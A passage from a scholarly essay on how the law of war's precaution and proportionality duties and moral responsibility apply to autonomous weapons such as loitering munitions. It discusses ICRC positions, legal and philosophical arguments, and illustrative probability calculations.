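When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, they rejected a draft that would have obliged attackers to "ensure" that every target was military. Britain considered that unrealistic, and the final text requires only what is feasible. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military needs. A commander may weigh the danger to a scouting party, or another unit's need for the only reconnaissance drone. An attacker who makes an honest mistake after a proper check therefore does not breach the duty, but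 one who checks nothing does, even if the target turns out to be a tank.

States disagree about how certain attackers must be. According to Sari, Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation. The strictest standard is in the Red Cross commentary of 1987, which calls for more information even if the doubt is slight. Many lawyers reject this standard because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Sari thinks looking for a fixed threshold is a mistake, since the certainty required should depend on the target's military value and the harm an error would do.

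These differences affect what the crew may do in the valley. When the scouts made their count, 96% of the vehicles that the classifier flagged were military, which would satisfy most of these standards. After civilians arrived and most of the column left, the share fell to 54%. Read literally, the Norwegian standard would still allow a strike on a flagged vehicle, but 54% would hardly meet a standard of reasonable certainty. The classifier's scores would not reflect the change, so judging how likely a flagged vehicle is to be military depends partly on information that the crew has and the munition lacks.

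### Assessing every possible strike in advance

Article 57 addresses those who plan or decide upon attacks. The ICRC argues that only humans do this, so only they can determine whether an attack is lawful. In its view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person must judge whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processing is good enough for the attack to comply with the law.

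Because an autonomous weapon selects its target after activation, the ICRC infers that people must make their legal judgements by the time they activate it. They cannot yet know which vehicle it will strike, so they must assess every strike it could make while active, anywhere in its area of operation, and allow for any relevant changes they can reasonably foresee.

Under this standard, the crew could not launch its munition just because most strikes would probably hit the column. The crew would also have to consider the farm truck that enters the valley in the thirty-fifth minute and the army truck that soldiers abandon to a family. The ICRC accepts that people can make such an assessment only under tight mission limits. It would also limit targets to objects that are military by nature, because their status is unlikely to change before the strike.

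Both steps of the argument can be challenged. A weapon that needs no further human intervention may still allow it, and the ICRC itself reports that operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons and can intervene. Activation is therefore the last point at which users can be sure of making a judgement, though they can sometimes make one later.

States also disagree about whether only people may make the judgements. In 2021, Boulanin and colleagues found a middle group, including Germany, Australia and Britain, which held that people alone are responsible but may, and perhaps should, rely on machines if that makes unlawful harm less likely.

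### No object to classify at launch

Sari agrees that people owe the duty, but argues that they cannot complete it when they activate the weapon. The crew can classify tanks as a category, but it has no particular tank to confirm. A particular vehicle is singled out only later, when the munition matches it to the target profile. Sari concludes that anyone who wants only people to make legal assessments must either reject all autonomous weapons or give up that requirement.

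According to Sari, the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti take the first course. They argue that the law of war requires attackers to exercise discretion, which automated systems cannot do, so all autonomous weapons are unlawful. Their position is consistent, but neither the ICRC nor most states share it. Governments are negotiating rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which would make little sense if all of them were already unlawful.

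Sari prefers to let the machine make part of the assessment, and cites three lawyers who allow this. Tim McFarland finds no explicit requirement that a person rather than software complete each step of targeting. William Boothby reads Article 57(2) as not specifying whether a human or a machine must take the precautions. He thinks a weapon that determines what to attack must make the necessary assessments itself if no human could ensure compliance beforehand. Marco Sassòli, who is more cautious, holds that the rules address only humans, but that planners may be far from the attack in time and place if they define its parameters and make sure the weapon has the information to apply them.

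Sassòli's version is the most persuasive of the three because it keeps people responsible for what the machine can and cannot detect. It also resembles ordinary command. An officer who orders a patrol to destroy any tank that comes down a road does not know which tank will come, and the soldiers confirm each one. A munition can take over that task, but it cannot hold the soldiers' legal duties, such as the duty to hold fire when a tank shows a white flag. The people who launch it must therefore account for a possible surrender themselves.

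Some lawyers object that a machine cannot apply the presumption of civilian status, because only a human mind can be in doubt. Sari answers that a weapon applies it by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a reasonable level. This holds only if the weapon's confidence is reliably low when a target's status is in doubt, and in Shaya's radar tests, software often misclassified unfamiliar images with high confidence.

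Sari holds that people must take part in verifying a target if they could feasibly do so more reliably than the machine, other things being equal. But Sari would let a sufficiently reliable machine perform all four parts of the duty if human checks would slow the attack until its military advantage disappeared. This goes further than the argument about individuation requires, because that argument shows only that a machine must confirm the particular object and gives no reason to let it classify the categories.

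### Three replies for the Red Cross

The ICRC could reply that a crew meets the duty by doing everything feasible, and nobody can examine a vehicle that the munition has not yet found. This reply works only if the crew had no better option, perhaps because the enemy was jamming every communications link, since the choice of weapon partly determines what is feasible. If the crew could have sent a remotely piloted drone, examining the vehicle was feasible until the crew chose the munition. The ICRC itself insists that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse omitting a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed.

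Another possible reply is that the attack begins at activation. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but does not specify when one begins. Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways to decide. Lawyers could ask when a person or object comes into direct danger, which might be when the weapon starts searching, when it identifies a possible target or when it selects one. Or they could look for the act that sets the attack in motion, as the treaty rules on mines appear to do by regulating where people place them. Activation is the step most like laying a mine, except perhaps when the weapon has to fly to a distant area before it starts searching. The United States has suggested that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack.

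Treating activation as the start of the attack usefully prevents the crew from postponing its legal duties until the munition finds something. But it does not answer Sari's objection, because the crew still does not know which vehicle the munition will strike.

The comparison with mines supports the ICRC's position better than the date does. States may lawfully lay anti-vehicle mines, under restrictions, although nobody verifies the vehicle that sets one off and the mine cannot. If Article 57 always required a check of the specific object after activation, it is hard to see how these mines could comply. Sari distinguishes mines from autonomous weapons because a mine reacts passively and does not choose between targets. But the duty to verify covers attacks with any weapon, so this difference does not explain why advance assessment should be enough for a mine but not for an autonomous weapon.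 A better explanation may be that mines have their own treaty, with rules on fencing and monitoring. The precedent is also not wholly reassuring, because most states later banned anti-personnel mines after concluding that such restrictions did not protect civilians well enough.

The most direct reply is the ICRC's own requirement that people judge whether the machine's processing is good enough. On this reading, the crew assesses the whole procedure in advance, including how well the software will match vehicles in this valley today, and the later match only carries out the crew's judgement. Sari objects that no clear line separates such technical work from legal assessment. That is a fair criticism of how the ICRC describes the division, but it narrows the dispute, because both sides accept that software may do the matching and that people are accountable for the result.

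In practice, the ICRC and Sari disagree mainly about objects whose status depends on their use, such as trucks that soldiers have taken over. The ICRC would keep autonomous weapons away from these trucks, whereas Sari would ask whether the weapon could classify them well enough. Present technology usually couldn't, so for now the two views would often lead to the same decision.

### The Harpy and a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250

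Sari tests the argument on two Israeli weapons. One, the Harpy, is a loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. Before launch, people decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, compile a library of their signals, set how closely a signal must match and choose a search area. The Harpy flies there and circles, for up to two and a half hours by one account. It compares any radar signal it detects with the library and dives at the source if they match. According to its manufacturer, the attack ends automatically if the radar stops transmitting.

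The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera and software that recognises targets by learned features. In standard use, the pilot chooses a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb before release, so the bomb is not an autonomous weapon when used this way. The manufacturer said in 2019 that users could set their own policy on whether a bomb may strike something else if it cannot find its target. It also said that automatic selection of a second target might be added later.

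Sari's model goes well beyond this known use. In it, operators send a similar weapon to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns without knowing where any of them are. The weapon classifies each object it finds, ranks those that qualify, divides its attack among them, tracks its chosen target and confirms the match before striking.

| Part of the duty | People before launch | Harpy after launch | Modelled weapon after launch |
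|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Choose the area and study what is in it | Detects radar signals | Searches the area and detects objects |
| Assessing reliability | Set how close a match must be | Compares each signal with the library | Scores each object against learned features |
| Legal classification | Decide which categories are lawful targets | Nothing | Nothing, unless it alters its own profiles |
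| Individuation | Nothing, because there is no specific object yet | Matches one source to a listed radar | Selects one object, tracks it and confirms the match |

Sari thinks the Harpy itself has little to verify because the signal it detects is the feature that defines the target category. That is mostly right, but a signal identifies the type of radar, not its owner. If both armies use the same model, the crew must know that only enemy radars of that model are in the area. Sari also sees no time between the match and the strike for circumstances to change. But the dive takes some time, since otherwise the Harpy would not need an automatic abort.

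The modelled weapon does more of the verifying. It relies on learned features, which may fit the legal category loosely. For example, a tracked excavator with its arm raised might resemble a self-propelled gun. The weapon must also follow the same object from detection to impact, and could switch to a civilian vehicle if two vehicles pass close together. Sari adds that if the weapon changed its own target profiles as it learned, it would begin to change the legal categories that people had approved. But the manufacturer describes the SPICE-250 as learning about targets before the strike. If people test and freeze the software before launch, the weapon cannot change those categories during the mission.

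In both cases Sari credits the machine with more of the reliability assessment than it performs. Intelligence staff ask whether a report is recent, whether its source is credible and whether the enemy may have planted it. Neither weapon makes comparable checks when it scores a match. A decoy transmitter that copied a listed radar signal perfectly would pass the Harpy's test. People must therefore do most of this assessment before launch, because it will not happen afterwards.

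### Proportionality after activation

Sari argues that attackers cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage until they know what the target is, where it is and who is near it. If a weapon selects the target, the rule of proportionality therefore applies only after activation, as does the duty to choose, among targets that offer a similar advantage, the one that endangers civilians least. The ICRC agrees that users cannot assess a strike in specific terms beforehand, but concludes that they must ensure every possible strike would be proportionate.

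The wording of the rule favours the ICRC's position on timing. The rule covers harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", and a commander can expect harm without knowing the exact target. If refugees fill the valley road, an attack with a large warhead may be disproportionate whichever tank it hits.

However, the average harm can be acceptable even when one possible strike would be excessive. Suppose that a munition could make any one of 80 equally likely strikes. In 79 of them no civilian would die, but in the other it would hit a tank beside a bus and kill 40 people. The expected harm is 40/80, or half a death, which a commander might accept for a tank, but 40 deaths would probably be excessive. The ICRC's insistence that no possible strike be excessive would rule out this launch, though it may require the commander to forgo an attack with a 79 in 80 chance of killing no civilians.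 The ICRC does let users count a strike's contribution to a larger operation, for example when loitering munitions destroy radars as part of an attack on the enemy's whole air-defence system.

A better way to save the 79 strikes would be to stop the one beside the bus after launch, and Sari gives attackers three ways to do this. They can have people assess each strike, but the weapon must then send those people its sensor data, and the attack slows down. They can automate the judgement, although Sari doubts that current AI can weigh the values involved. Or they can program the weapon to disengage whenever civilians may be at risk, which requires less advanced technology but makes the weapon less useful.

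A commander could partly automate the judgement by setting, before launch, the highest number of civilian deaths acceptable for each type of target. The weapon would then only have to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. But destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops has more military value than destroying one that has broken down, and a fixed limit can't reflect that difference. For the limit to be acceptable in both situations, the commander would have to base it on the tank with the least military value.

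The number of targets lost by disengaging depends on how crowded the area is. Suppose vehicles stand at random along four kilometres of road, and the munition holds fire if it detects a civilian vehicle within 50 metres of its target. With 20 civilian vehicles, an average of 20 × 100/4,000 = 0.5 will be that close to a target, and the chance that none will be is about *e*^−0.5, or 61%. The munition could then strike 5.8 of the 9.5 military vehicles that it correctly flags. An hour later, with 80 civilian vehicles, the average is 2 and the chance falls to 14%, leaving 1.3 that it could strike.

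The rule thus restricts the munition most when civilians are in most danger, as it should. But it works only if the software recognises the civilian vehicles as civilian, and it cannot protect people the software does not detect, such as a family sheltering in a cellar. Sari also points out that it will be harder for a weapon to avoid all damage to civilian objects than to avoid civilians. Almost any explosion in a village, for example, will damage a house.

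### Does the duty to cancel require an abort link?

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states read this as an indirect requirement to supervise an autonomous weapon and keep the power to veto its attacks. Others object that such a requirement could outlaw "fire-and-forget" missiles, which armed forces have long used and cannot recall after launch. They also doubt that supervision would add much when combat moves at machine speed.

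The ICRC wants designers to let users monitor autonomous weapons and deactivate them in time. If a weapon does not allow this, it should destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that switches it off once it no longer serves its purpose. Accepting this alternative implies that a weapon without a communications link to its user is not automatically unlawful. But the ICRC maintains that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, and cites the duty to cancel an attack in support.

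The duty applies only if a mistake becomes apparent, and a crew without a link sees no video that could reveal one. The crew may still learn of a mistake in another way, for instance if it hears of a truce that lets the enemy evacuate a town in army trucks, but it cannot stop the munition. An attacker who left out the link to avoid learning of mistakes would defeat the purpose of the duty.

The comparison with fire-and-forget missiles also weakens as flights get longer, because being unable to recall a weapon matters more when there is more time for something to happen that should stop the attack. Suppose the chance of such an event is one in a thousand each minute. The risk is then 0.1% for a missile that flies for one minute and about 14% (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰) for a munition that searches for 150 minutes.

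Article 57(2)(b) is therefore a weak basis for requiring a link in every weapon. The separate duty to choose means of attack that minimise civilian harm is a stronger basis. The ICRC thinks this duty may sometimes oblige users to prefer a weapon they can quickly deactivate. If civilians might enter the area, a crew with two otherwise equal munitions should normally send the one with a link. If jamming would make the link useless, the crew gains little by choosing that munition and needs a shorter search instead.

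An automatic abort built into the weapon is only a partial substitute. The Harpy breaks off its attack when a radar stops transmitting, even though a silent radar is still a military objective. Nothing in the manufacturer's description suggests that the Harpy would break off if an ambulance stopped beside the radar.

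## Does early guidance leave no one morally responsible?

Suppose soldiers abandon an army truck, a family drives away in it, and a munition destroys it. The engineers tested the software properly and the crew kept the search area small, but the munition had no data link, so nobody could call off the strike. Several people helped cause the deaths, but it is hard to say that any of them did wrong. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that the harm would normally call for blame but no one deserves it. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann 2023), a survey of the debate, contrasts such hard cases with easy ones, such as an engineer who deliberately programs a weapon to attack civilians.

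Devitt writes that people are morally responsible for a decision only if they were free and able to make it, knew enough, and could reasonably foresee the consequences. Early guidance makes these conditions harder to meet, because the people who give it finish before the weapon finds a target.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. This is not a malfunction. The aircraft's software registers the surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argues that nobody could fairly stand trial in the pilot's place:

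1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what a highly autonomous weapon does, because they can neither control nor predict its choices.
3. The commander who sends it cannot either, because orders influence its choices but do not determine them.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer.
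5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the demand that someone be answerable for killing on respect for the enemy. He writes that an army that kills without anyone accepting responsibility treats people like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that make it normal for people to die with no one answerable. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

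Programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the people who use it anyway are responsible instead. And if the weapon learns from experience, its behaviour may depend more on that experience than on the original program. Sparrow compares holding the programmers responsible in that case to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

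The commander is a harder case. An officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are similar. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because it would then be more like a child soldier. Children make choices that their commanders do not fully control, but they do not understand those choices well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow admits that an army could decide to hold the commander responsible anyway, but he thinks this would be unfair.

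### Where timing enters the argument

The timing of guidance matters to the claims about programmers and commanders, because those claims depend on how much these people controlled and foresaw. It does not affect the need for an answerable person or the difficulty of punishing a machine. Sparrow attributes the loss of control to the weapon's autonomy, not to the time since it was guided. But the longer a weapon operates without guidance, the more its behaviour depends on events that the people guiding it had not seen.

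In Devitt's example, an expert archer waits for a lull in the wind before shooting, but the wind may still pick up and move the arrow in flight. The archer's control therefore depends partly on how long the arrow takes to land and what could happen in the meantime. With autonomous weapons, an engineer's guidance may take effect years later, a crew's within forty minutes and an operator's within seconds.

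Delay makes particular deaths much harder to foresee, but it has less effect on foresight of the general risk. If the stretch of valley has 20 civilian vehicles and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of such vehicles, with independent errors, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Over ten such missions the chance is 98%. A commander who orders all ten, with munitions that strike whatever they flag, cannot know which family will be attacked but can be almost certain that one will be. Not knowing which family does not excuse the commander, just as a driver who speeds past a school every morning is not excused by being unable to foresee which child will run into the road.

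When people guide a weapon early, they lose only the ability to foresee surprises, such as a truce that lets the enemy evacuate a town in army trucks. Sparrow's argument is therefore much narrower than it first appears. It applies best to weapons that keep learning in the field, because their previously measured error rates may no longer hold.

Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve every strike would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement because combat is getting faster and enemies can jam the communication links it depends on. He also doubts that approval always makes the approver responsible. If a fighter pilot attacks because a computer wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile, for example, it is still unclear who is responsible for the computer's error.

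### Robillard's dilemma

The philosopher Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, thinks the responsibility gap comes from confusion about what the machine is. In his view, an autonomous weapon either is a moral agent or isn't. If it is, it is responsible for what it does, and it may also have rights, so sending it to war could wrong it. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who contributed to the harm, to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have acted differently. If none of them could have known, the death was an accident, like one caused by an unforeseeable fault in any other weapon.

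Robillard compares the software to an institution, arguing that a set of rules for choosing targets has the same moral standing whether a computer or an office full of clerks follows it. Nobody would blame the clerks' filing system for a death. Talk of a responsibility gap may encourage designers and commanders to stop examining their own part in a death. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he calls it incoherent to hold that a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them.

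Child soldiers are the main difficulty for this view. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them, so the combination is coherent. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that children can be in this position but deny that it leaves no one responsible for killings in war. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Handing a dangerous task to someone nearly competent is negligence. That seems right, and it would apply equally to a commander who released a nearly competent machine.

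A commenter on Robillard's post raised a more practical objection. When software learns its targets from data, so many people are involved in a strike, and each is so weakly connected to it, that nobody may be able to work out whom to blame. Robillard's argument shows that responsibility must lie with people if it lies anywhere, but not how to identify them.

The machine's behaviour is also not always a delayed human decision. The crew over the valley decided to attack army trucks, but nobody decided to attack army trucks that were carrying civilians under a truce. That strike follows from the crew's decision but does not carry out any decision a person made.

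### Answering for the decision to launch

However, someone did decide to launch the munition. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes this point about Sparrow's commander, who could choose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors when operating by itself. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) likewise rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm.

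*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) argues that a weapon operating entirely without supervision can still be an extension of its user's will. Wood borrows a distinction between the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them. A combatant who knows that an anti-tank weapon confuses bulldozers with tanks might launch it only at night, when few bulldozers are working. If the weapon hits one anyway, Wood holds that the combatant was still in control, just as a soldier controls a grenade without controlling where each fragment goes. His argument requires users to understand the weapon well enough to foresee its likely effects, and it excludes weapons that learn in the field.

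Wood contrasts such weapons with systems to which people hand over their own judgement. His main example is decision-support software, because people who see a machine's recommendation first may defer to it. By this standard, the Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds reviewing each name generated by Lavender exercised less control than a crew that carefully planned an autonomous attack, even though they approved every name.

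The main objection is that a person can control a weapon without being to blame for a death it causes. Wood says that a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun and uses it with gross negligence. He is to blame because he is negligent. A commander who had a good reason to attack, chose the best available weapon and took every precaution was not negligent, so Wood's argument gives no reason to blame that commander for the bulldozer driver's death. The fact that errors were foreseeable is not enough for blame either. Everyone knows that machines can fail, so if foreseeability were enough, everyone who used a machine would be to blame for its every failure.

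### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths would leave nobody to blame, but deny that this makes the weapons wrong. They start with the example of a bridge, which an engineer must build to a required standard and an official must inspect, and whose weight limit drivers must obey. If the bridge collapses because one of these people failed to do their part, that person is to blame. If a flood expected once in 300 years sweeps it away, nobody may be to blame, because making every bridge strong enough to survive such a flood would waste resources.

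They call the required reliability a "tolerance level" and divide the duties for autonomous weapons in the same way. Public authorities must set and enforce the level, engineers must build weapons that meet it, and commanders must use the weapons only in the conditions the level was set for. Suppose the level permits one attack on a civilian for every hundred on combatants. If everyone has done their part, nobody is to blame for that attack on a civilian.

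This excuse holds only if the weapons expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as technology allows. Simpson and Müller compare the weapons to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam may burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers are better off if it makes them less likely to drown overall.

That comparison assumes the amount of fighting stays the same. Suppose a human force would kill 10 civilians in 100 raids and an autonomous one would kill 5. If the army orders 300 raids because it no longer risks its own soldiers, the autonomous force will kill 15. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that it is a serious objection that autonomous weapons make war too easy, but they treat it as separate from the question of responsibility.

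Their account also shows that people can deserve blame for a pattern of deaths even when no single death proves a fault. If the tolerance level is one civilian target per hundred strikes, 200 strikes should hit about two. If they hit eight, bad luck is a poor explanation, because chance alone would produce eight or more only about once in a thousand times. Either the weapon does not meet the standard or commanders are using it in the wrong places, and anyone who keeps launching it without finding out why is to blame for what follows.

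Sparrow accepts accidents too, so much of the disagreement with him is about how common blameless deaths would be. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, describes his argument that a gap in accountability matters only if it is larger than the one human soldiers already leave. A soldier who shoots a civilian by honest mistake, for example, has not committed a war crime. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out something Sparrow values, which is that investigators can ask the soldier what he saw and why he fired, and the soldier can apologise to the family.

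Someone could still answer in part for a death caused by a machine. Simpson and Müller distinguish being responsible from being blameworthy. A company that sells a useful malaria drug, knowing that a few patients will hallucinate, may owe those patients compensation without having done wrong. Similarly, a commander could owe the family an explanation and help in obtaining payment. If that counts as answering for a death, most of the responsibility gap closes. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who ties responsibility to deserving punishment, and no reply to him shows that a truly careful commander deserves punishment.

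### Sharing responsibility along the chain

It may be a mistake to look only at the commander when assigning responsibility. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility for autonomous weapons. In the strongest version of this idea, people answer for the decisions their role gave them. Engineers answer for the target profile, senior officers for approving the type of mission, and the crew for the boundary and the time limit. The Minab strike shows why this approach is attractive. No single decision explains why missiles hit a school, but the failure to update the database, the cuts to the civilian-harm team and the reported decision to ignore warnings can each be traced to people who had a duty to do better.

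A common objection is that each person's share of responsibility may be too small to matter, such as 2% of the blame when 50 people contributed to a strike. Oimann replies that responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves. If five people together push an occupied car off a cliff, each is fully responsible for the murder.

This reply works for the people at the cliff because each of them does something terrible. It helps less when each contribution is minor. If five officials each take a shortcut that raises the risk of a wrongful strike by 10%, together they raise it by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Each shortcut alone might earn a mild rebuke. Blaming all five officials severely would be unfair, but five mild rebukes seem too little when a family has been killed. The best answer is to give someone the job of assessing the combined risk, because that person would then be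 at fault for failing to notice it.

Early guidance makes the designer's role more important. Oimann points out that designers of autonomous weapons make some of the targeting decisions that used to belong only to users. A designer can be at fault for a bad design, but that does not by itself settle who is at fault for using the weapon in a particular place.

Some philosophers would hold the group itself responsible. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) proposes a political form of collective responsibility. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) finds that this idea could help but would still prohibit weapons that nobody supervises, so one can accept collective responsibility and still reject early guidance alone. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the idea will rarely be needed, because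 in almost every case somebody is plainly responsible for deploying the weapon.

Another proposal, from Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, is that someone of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. Victims' relatives would then know whom to hold responsible, and the volunteer would have a strong reason to be careful. But agreeing to take the blame does not make the volunteer guilty, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's sentence for theft is not guilty of the theft.

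### Two conditions for meaningful human control

These replies all concern whom to hold responsible after something has gone wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask instead how people should design and use a weapon so that no responsibility gap arises. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people have the control needed for responsibility if an action comes from their own decision-making and that decision-making responds to reasons. For example, a driver who would stop on seeing a child in the road has this kind of control but would lose it during a seizure.

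Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions for an autonomous system:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** People can trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and use who properly understood what it could do and their own moral role in its effects.

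Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike, and having someone do so by reflex is not enough to satisfy them.

Guidance at the design stage comes closest to satisfying both conditions by itself in a ship's missile defence. Engineers can know years ahead that the reason for firing will nearly always be the same and that the relevant facts will be the speed and course of an incoming object. Even here, an officer has to decide when to switch the system on, and friendly aircraft may be nearby.

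An anti-tank munition is much less promising. Its designers can make it respond to the difference between a tank and a tractor, but not to refugees on a particular road, because they do not know about them. They could add a general rule, such as holding fire near any civilian vehicle, but each rule covers only the situations they thought of. Tracing fails for a similar reason. The engineers understand the software but not the mission, so a strike caused by a mislabelled tractor traces back to them, but one caused by a badly drawn boundary does not. Pre-launch guidance can fill much of this gap if the crew understands the munition's weaknesses, and a written record such as Devitt's advance control directive could help show that the crew understood them.

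Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that autonomous weapons can meet the tracking condition, for much the same reasons that Sharkey and Asaro gave against building the law into machines. Wood replies with the example of a thermostat. If he forgets that a colleague with a medical condition is visiting, the thermostat will not warm the office for the colleague's sake, but he still controls it and is at fault. He adds that no law requires weapons to respond to reasons.

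In the thermostat example, someone can be to blame for the colleague's illness even though the device tracks no moral reasons, so tracing matters more than tracking for closing the responsibility gap. But being able to blame someone doesn't prevent the illness. Tracking matters because it prevents some of the harm that people would otherwise have to answer for. A weapon that met only the tracing condition could kill many civilians, even if it were clear who was at fault.

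### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that the person at the console may be the wrong one to blame, so adding someone at the last moment may not solve the problem of tracing responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

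Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of an Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 may be another, because the crew fired the interceptor itself but relied on the software's mistaken classification.

A fair test of an operator's blame is whether a careful person could have done better in the same position. The hurried operator in the earlier example rejected 20% of the false flags. If that is the best anyone could do in the time allowed, the other 80% would lead to mistaken strikes whoever was at the console. Blaming the operator for those strikes would be wrong and would distract from the responsibility of whoever set the pace. Douer and Meyer's measure of human contribution supports this conclusion, since it put that operator's share of the outcome at only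 about 9%.

The test does not excuse everyone who acts late. People dispute whether the second attack on the bridge at Grdelica was justified, but by then the crew knew about the train and had a real choice.

Sparrow fears that nobody will deserve the blame, while Elish fears that someone will be blamed without deserving it. Both can happen in the same case. If investigators struggle to find the fault among engineers, reviewers and planners, they may settle on the operator. An army might even keep a nominal supervisor partly to take the blame. Sparrow similarly fears that an army might punish commanders for things they could not control, just to have someone to punish.

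### How people assign blame in experiments

The accidents Elish describes show that blame is sometimes misplaced, but not how often. Researchers have used invented stories, mostly about civilian technology, to test how people assign blame.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) comes closest to the case of a supervisor who fails to correct a machine. In one of its experiments, 973 Americans read about cars that killed five pedestrians when the driver could have killed one instead. The human might drive alone, supervise the machine, be supervised by it, or leave all the driving to it. Participants rated how much blame the human deserved, and how much the car, the company or the programmer deserved. Across the paper's experiments, people blamed whichever driver made the only mistake, human or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Elish would predict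 roughly the same for an operator who misses a classifier's error.

People do sometimes blame designers, however. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), more than 500 people judged stories about harmful algorithms, and they blamed the developer more when the machine's error led to a patient's death. Blame for the developer depended more on how unfair people thought the system was, while blame for the user depended more on how harmful they thought the outcome was. If people judge weapons the same way, they could blame a crew more for a strike that killed ten people than for an equally careless one that killed nobody, and blame engineers more for software that singled out a particular group.

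Blame also depends on who carries out the act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 160 people read about a human and an AI involved in a hacking attack. The AI had little agency in the stories given to 78 of them and a medium amount in those given to the other 82. When the human did the hacking, participants blamed the human more than the AI. In the medium-agency stories, they blamed the AI more than the human when the AI did the hacking, and they thought whichever one did the hacking was better able to foresee the harm.

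An autonomous munition carries out the strike itself, so this result suggests that people might blame the machine and put little blame on the commander. If an operator has to press a button first, the same tendency would lead them to blame the operator. The experiment concerned hacking, and people may react differently to deaths in war. It also measured whom people blame, not whom they should blame. But if the pattern holds in war, an army could change who gets the blame for a mistaken strike by adding or removing a button, even if the button didn't affect whether the strike went ahead.

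## Who can be held legally liable for a wrongful strike

If human error causes a loitering munition searching for self-propelled guns to kill a farmer on a tractor, the legal consequences depend heavily on what the error was.

In the training-data version of this case, engineers at a private company chose the training images four years before the war. None of the images showed a tractor carrying a long spray boom, and the software mistakes the farmer's boom for a gun barrel. In the search-area version, the software performs as expected from testing, but the crew draws a wide boundary based on a three-week-old report that the farmers have fled. Nobody in the crew has opened a newer report that the farmers have come back for the harvest. In the veto version, the munition sends video to an operator, who has eight seconds to stop the strike but does not do so.

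| Version | War crime by the person who made the mistake | Criminal liability of the commander | Responsibility of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Almost impossible to prove | Only if a subordinate committed a crime | Possible if the state reviewed the weapon badly |
| Search area | Only if the crew knew of the risk, and perhaps not even then | Only if the crew committed a crime | Strong case |
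| Veto | Very unlikely | Only if the operator committed a crime | Disputed |

The farmer's family could also sue for damages, but immunity would probably block the lawsuit in every version.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

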